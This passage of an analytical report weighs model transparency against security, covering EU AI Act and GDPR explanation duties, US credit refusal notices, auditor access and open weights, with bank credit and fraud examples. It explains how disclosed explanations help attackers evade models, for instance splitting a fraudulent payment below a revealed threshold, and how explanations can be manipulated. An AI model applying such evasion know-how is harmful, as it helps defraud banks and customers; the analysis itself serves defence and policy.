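No gradient attacks are known, which may be because attackers have cheaper methods and would ignore gradients even if they had them, or because operators hide so much that attackers have to use other methods. In the first case hiding gradients protects against almost nobody, while in the second secrecy is working. The surveys and case studies fit both explanations. Comparing attacks on similar systems that disclose different amounts would help show which is right, but none of these studies does that. The main evidence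 also dates from 2021 to 2023 and may be out of date, because attackers need to spend less on skilled labour when software can write and run the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues say researchers usually ignore that cost.

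## Duties to explain and access by role

An operator may have to disclose information it would prefer to keep secret. A bank that refuses a loan often has to give reasons, and a company that sells software for sorting job applications has to tell buyers how well it works. How much this helps an attacker depends on what the operator must disclose, who receives it and how often they can ask.

### The EU's AI Act

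Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those listed in Annex III for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. If a bank buys a credit model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Under the AI Act's *Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, the provider's instructions to the deployer must state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's technical means of explaining its output.

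None of this requires weights, gradients or scores. A general robustness figure should help an attacker very little, since Fenaux and colleagues found that hiding whether a model had any defence made a difference of only about a quarter of a percentage point. The list of known circumstances is more sensitive. If Cylance had known about the game's text strings and named them in its instructions, an attacker would have needed little else. Providers can describe such a weakness in general terms, but instructions sent to thousands of buyers will not stay confidential.

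Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attack. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* page names evasion among the attacks and requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A separate paragraph covers ordinary errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of changed outputs from natural ones, such as a shift in the data. A provider therefore can't show resistance to evasion just by showing that the model works on blurry photographs. The article sets no minimum score and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

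According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision has the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. To do that, a loan applicant needs to know, for example, that the bank counted a debt they had already repaid, but they don't need an input gradient.

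Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 15. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

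Article 86 is not on the postponed list, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 as unchanged. The right to an explanation therefore seems to exist already, but only for high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those start in December 2027. For systems already in use by then, the amended Act applies to operators only if the design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On a literal reading, a borrower can't yet use Article 86 against a bank's existing credit model, though a court might read the provisions differently.

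### The GDPR and the ten-euro phone contract

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, matters more for now. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the equivalent GDPR right. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, mainly those made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 is broader in one respect, since it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output.

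The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. As the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, the company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". A court-appointed expert thought she should receive much more:

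- her personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value;
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule.

The formula and the intervals together come close to white-box access. An applicant who knows the point at which a factor changes value knows how far they have to move it. If the list of scores also included the underlying data, an attacker could use it directly to train a copy of the model.

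The Court of Justice of the EU did not adopt that list as the general standard. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

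That suggestion is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court's reasons concern what people can understand, but its preference has both a security benefit and a risk. Withholding the formula protects the rule as a whole, but a counterfactual can give the applicant an input that passes.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. National law may not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets, as Austria's did. The ruling remains the best guide to the current duty because the proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

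### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. "You did not reach the required score" is not enough. But the regulation's official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without adding "too short".

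Under the commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of other applicants and listing the factors with the largest shortfalls. On a linear model, with all applicants as the comparison group, this is the same arithmetic as SHAP, except that the applicant receives only the names of the top factors. If the model has 30 factors, an ordered list of four contains less than 20 bits of information. A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the numerical credit score if it used one from a credit bureau.

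The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific, accurate reasons. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the current status of both circulars needs checking before anyone relies on them. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing guidance does not change it.

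### What an attacker could use

| Duty | Who receives the information | Most useful part for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | deployers | known circumstances that reduce robustness |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the affected person | which features mattered most |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | the affected person | how different data would have changed the result |
| US credit law | the refused applicant | names of up to about four factors, sometimes a credit bureau's score |

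None of these duties requires an operator to return input gradients, or to run an interface that explains any input a customer sends. The rights of affected persons concern decisions actually made about them, and the GDPR's preamble refers to access "at reasonable intervals". An evasion attack on a deep network usually needs explanations for many inputs that the attacker chooses. An operator who offers an unlimited explanation interface has therefore made a product decision that the law doesn't require.

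Simple models are easier to reconstruct from explanations. In the loan example from the section on counterfactuals, the lender refuses an application when 0.1 × total debt + 0.2 × largest card balance − 2.4 is positive, with amounts in thousands of euros. One applicant might learn that the lender would have accepted a total debt of 8,000 euros on a single card, and another that it would have accepted a total of 10,000 euros with at most 7,000 on any card. If they compare letters, they can use those two points to work out the boundary for all applicants. A linear model with 30 features would take 30 such points, which a group of borrowers or a fraudster with false identities could collect.

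Sometimes the name of a factor is enough to show an applicant how to game the model. An applicant whose refusal letter lists "balance on a single card" can work out the trick of moving debt to a second card. If that factor was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender cannot lawfully leave it out of the letter and has to fix the model instead.

### Why auditors ask for more than queries

An auditor has to find out whether the operator's claims are true, including claims the operator would rather not have tested. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), argues that auditors can't do this with queries alone. With the weights, they can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internal workings and fine-tune it to see what abilities its safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box"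 access to documentation, code, data and the developer's test results.

Evasion attacks provide good evidence for the first of these claims. White-box attacks often succeeded against the robust models that Djilani and colleagues tested, but an auditor with only a substitute model would have found almost no weaknesses in those models.

Explanations can't replace this access, because an operator can manipulate them. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys ways to change a model so that its predictions stay almost the same while its explanations look quite different. In the loan example, real borrowers had all their debt on one card, but LIME would test variations in which the two amounts differ. A dishonest lender could discriminate whenever the amounts are equal and apply an innocent rule otherwise. LIME's explanations would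 then mostly reflect the innocent rule.

Queries can miss rare behaviour too. Suppose a model misbehaves only when 20 yes-or-no features have one particular combination of values. An auditor who sends 10,000 random inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering the misbehaviour. If the model is a decision tree, an auditor who can read it will see the branch for that combination. A deep network has no such readable branch, so full access improves the auditor's chances of finding the misbehaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

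The security objections are serious. Each person who can copy the weights is another possible leak, auditors may also work for competitors, and a report on unrepaired weaknesses is valuable to an attacker. These objections count most heavily against giving auditors their own copy of the model. For most tests they don't need one, and there are several ways to work without it:

- **A secure site.** Auditors work on the developer's premises or in another controlled facility, on machines without an outside connection. They bring their own test programs, and staff check what leaves the building.
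- **A supervised interface.** Auditors send tests, the developer runs them on the model, and the interface returns the results. If it returns exact gradients, it may give away a small network completely, as Milli and colleagues showed. If it returns only how many of 5,000 images an attack fooled, each answer contains about 12 bits, but the auditors have to trust that the developer tested the right model.
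- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months, with access to staff and internal records. They can notice problems that nobody thought to write a test for. They may also come to depend on the goodwill of their hosts.

The secure site seems the best default for testing evasion, because auditors can use gradients freely there and still take only summary results away.

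Developers have started to make commitments of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, which commits signatories to use independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models in most cases. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given British and American government testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, as well as live scores from the classifiers that guard the models. It said the scores helped the testers refine their attacks, which is consistent with the results on image classifiers.

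Regulators can also compel access. The amended AI Act, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows the Commission's AI Office to order operators to provide access to their systems and explanations of them, and to appoint independent auditors. The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs an investigation. The power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include some systems that financial institutions provide. The wording does not make clear whether "access" includes the weights.

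### Publishing the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives everyone white-box access, so anyone can fine-tune the model and test attacks without querying the operator. Nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded, whereas an operator can switch off an explanation service, although any copies attackers have already made will remain. If the developer releases a corrected version, people can keep using the old one, and products built on the old one keep its weaknesses.

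Publishing a model also helps defenders a great deal. Most of the experiments on image classifiers in the earlier sections needed public models, and so did RobustBench. Outsiders can check the developer's claims without permission, repeat each other's tests and train their own robust versions. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep its patients' data in the building.

Publishing a model can also put third parties at risk. Jia and colleagues used open image encoders to attack commercial models whose owners had published nothing. But once several similar encoders are public, one more adds little to what attackers can do. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing what attackers can do with and without an explanation, and the same comparison is equally useful for open models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar view in July 2024.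 It judged the marginal risks of open weights too uncertain to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring those risks.

A developer can widen access to a model later but can't narrow it after publishing the weights, so it makes sense to let auditors work with the weights first and to fix any problems they find. This argument is strong for a model whose only task is to catch people trying to evade it, but weak for an ordinary image classifier, because dozens of similar models are already online.

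### A bank's credit model and its fraud model

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, advises developers to rank aims such as explainability, robustness and privacy separately for each application, and to involve the people subject to the model's decisions. A bank that uses one model to decide on loans and another to block suspicious payments would therefore rank these aims separately for each model. The paper's list of conflicts includes explanations that attackers can distort, but not explanations that help attackers evade the model, so the bank would have to add that conflict itself.

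For the credit model, explainability should come first. Refused applicants need to know why they were refused so that they can correct errors and decide what to do next, and most of them are honest. The bank can also remove much of the danger by basing the score on total debt alone, for example 0.3 × total debt − 2.4. This formula gives the same decisions as the old rule on past borrowers. Moving debt to another card would no longer change the score, so the bank could publish the whole formula as long as it checks the debts against reliable records.

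The fraud model has no equivalent repair, because the thief chooses most of what it sees. Suppose it blocks a payment when

0.4 × amount in thousands + 1 (if the payee is new) + 0.8 (if the device is new) − 2

is positive. A thief with a stolen password tries to send 3,000 to a new payee from a new device. The score is 1, and the bank blocks the payment. If the bank explains that it would have allowed anything under 500, the thief can send eight payments of 375, each with a score of −0.05.

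An honest customer making the same payment hardly needs that explanation, because they can prove who they are and the bank can then release the full 3,000. A loan applicant has no comparable way to resolve a refusal. The thief can also try more payments in a day than most people make loan applications in a year.

The law partly reflects this difference. Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that assess creditworthiness but expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud. The GDPR can still apply to a fraud model, for example if the model closes a customer's account without human involvement. National legislation may restrict access to protect crime detection, but a bank can't grant itself that exemption. If the bank claims that the fraud rule is a trade secret, it has to let the authority or the court decide.

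| Role | Credit model | Fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| affected person | the main reasons, and what would have changed the decision | that the bank blocked the payment, how to confirm it and how to complain |
| bank staff | scores, attributions and known weaknesses | the same for the cases they investigate, with a record of each look-up |
| regulator | documents, data and test results, and the model itself if these are not enough | the same |
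| outside auditor | full access at a secure site, to test for discrimination and gaming | full access at a secure site, to test for discrimination and evasion |
| public | the features, error rates for different groups and possibly the formula | the purpose, the kinds of data and the rate of false alarms |

The bank's auditor matters more for the fraud model than for the credit model. If the credit model relies on something it shouldn't, refused applicants may notice it in the letter explaining the refusal and complain. Customers whose payments are blocked get no such letter, so they can't tell whether the fraud model treats foreign names or unusual working hours as suspicious. The auditor has to check that for them, and needs the model's weights, the past cases and the authority to make the bank change the model.
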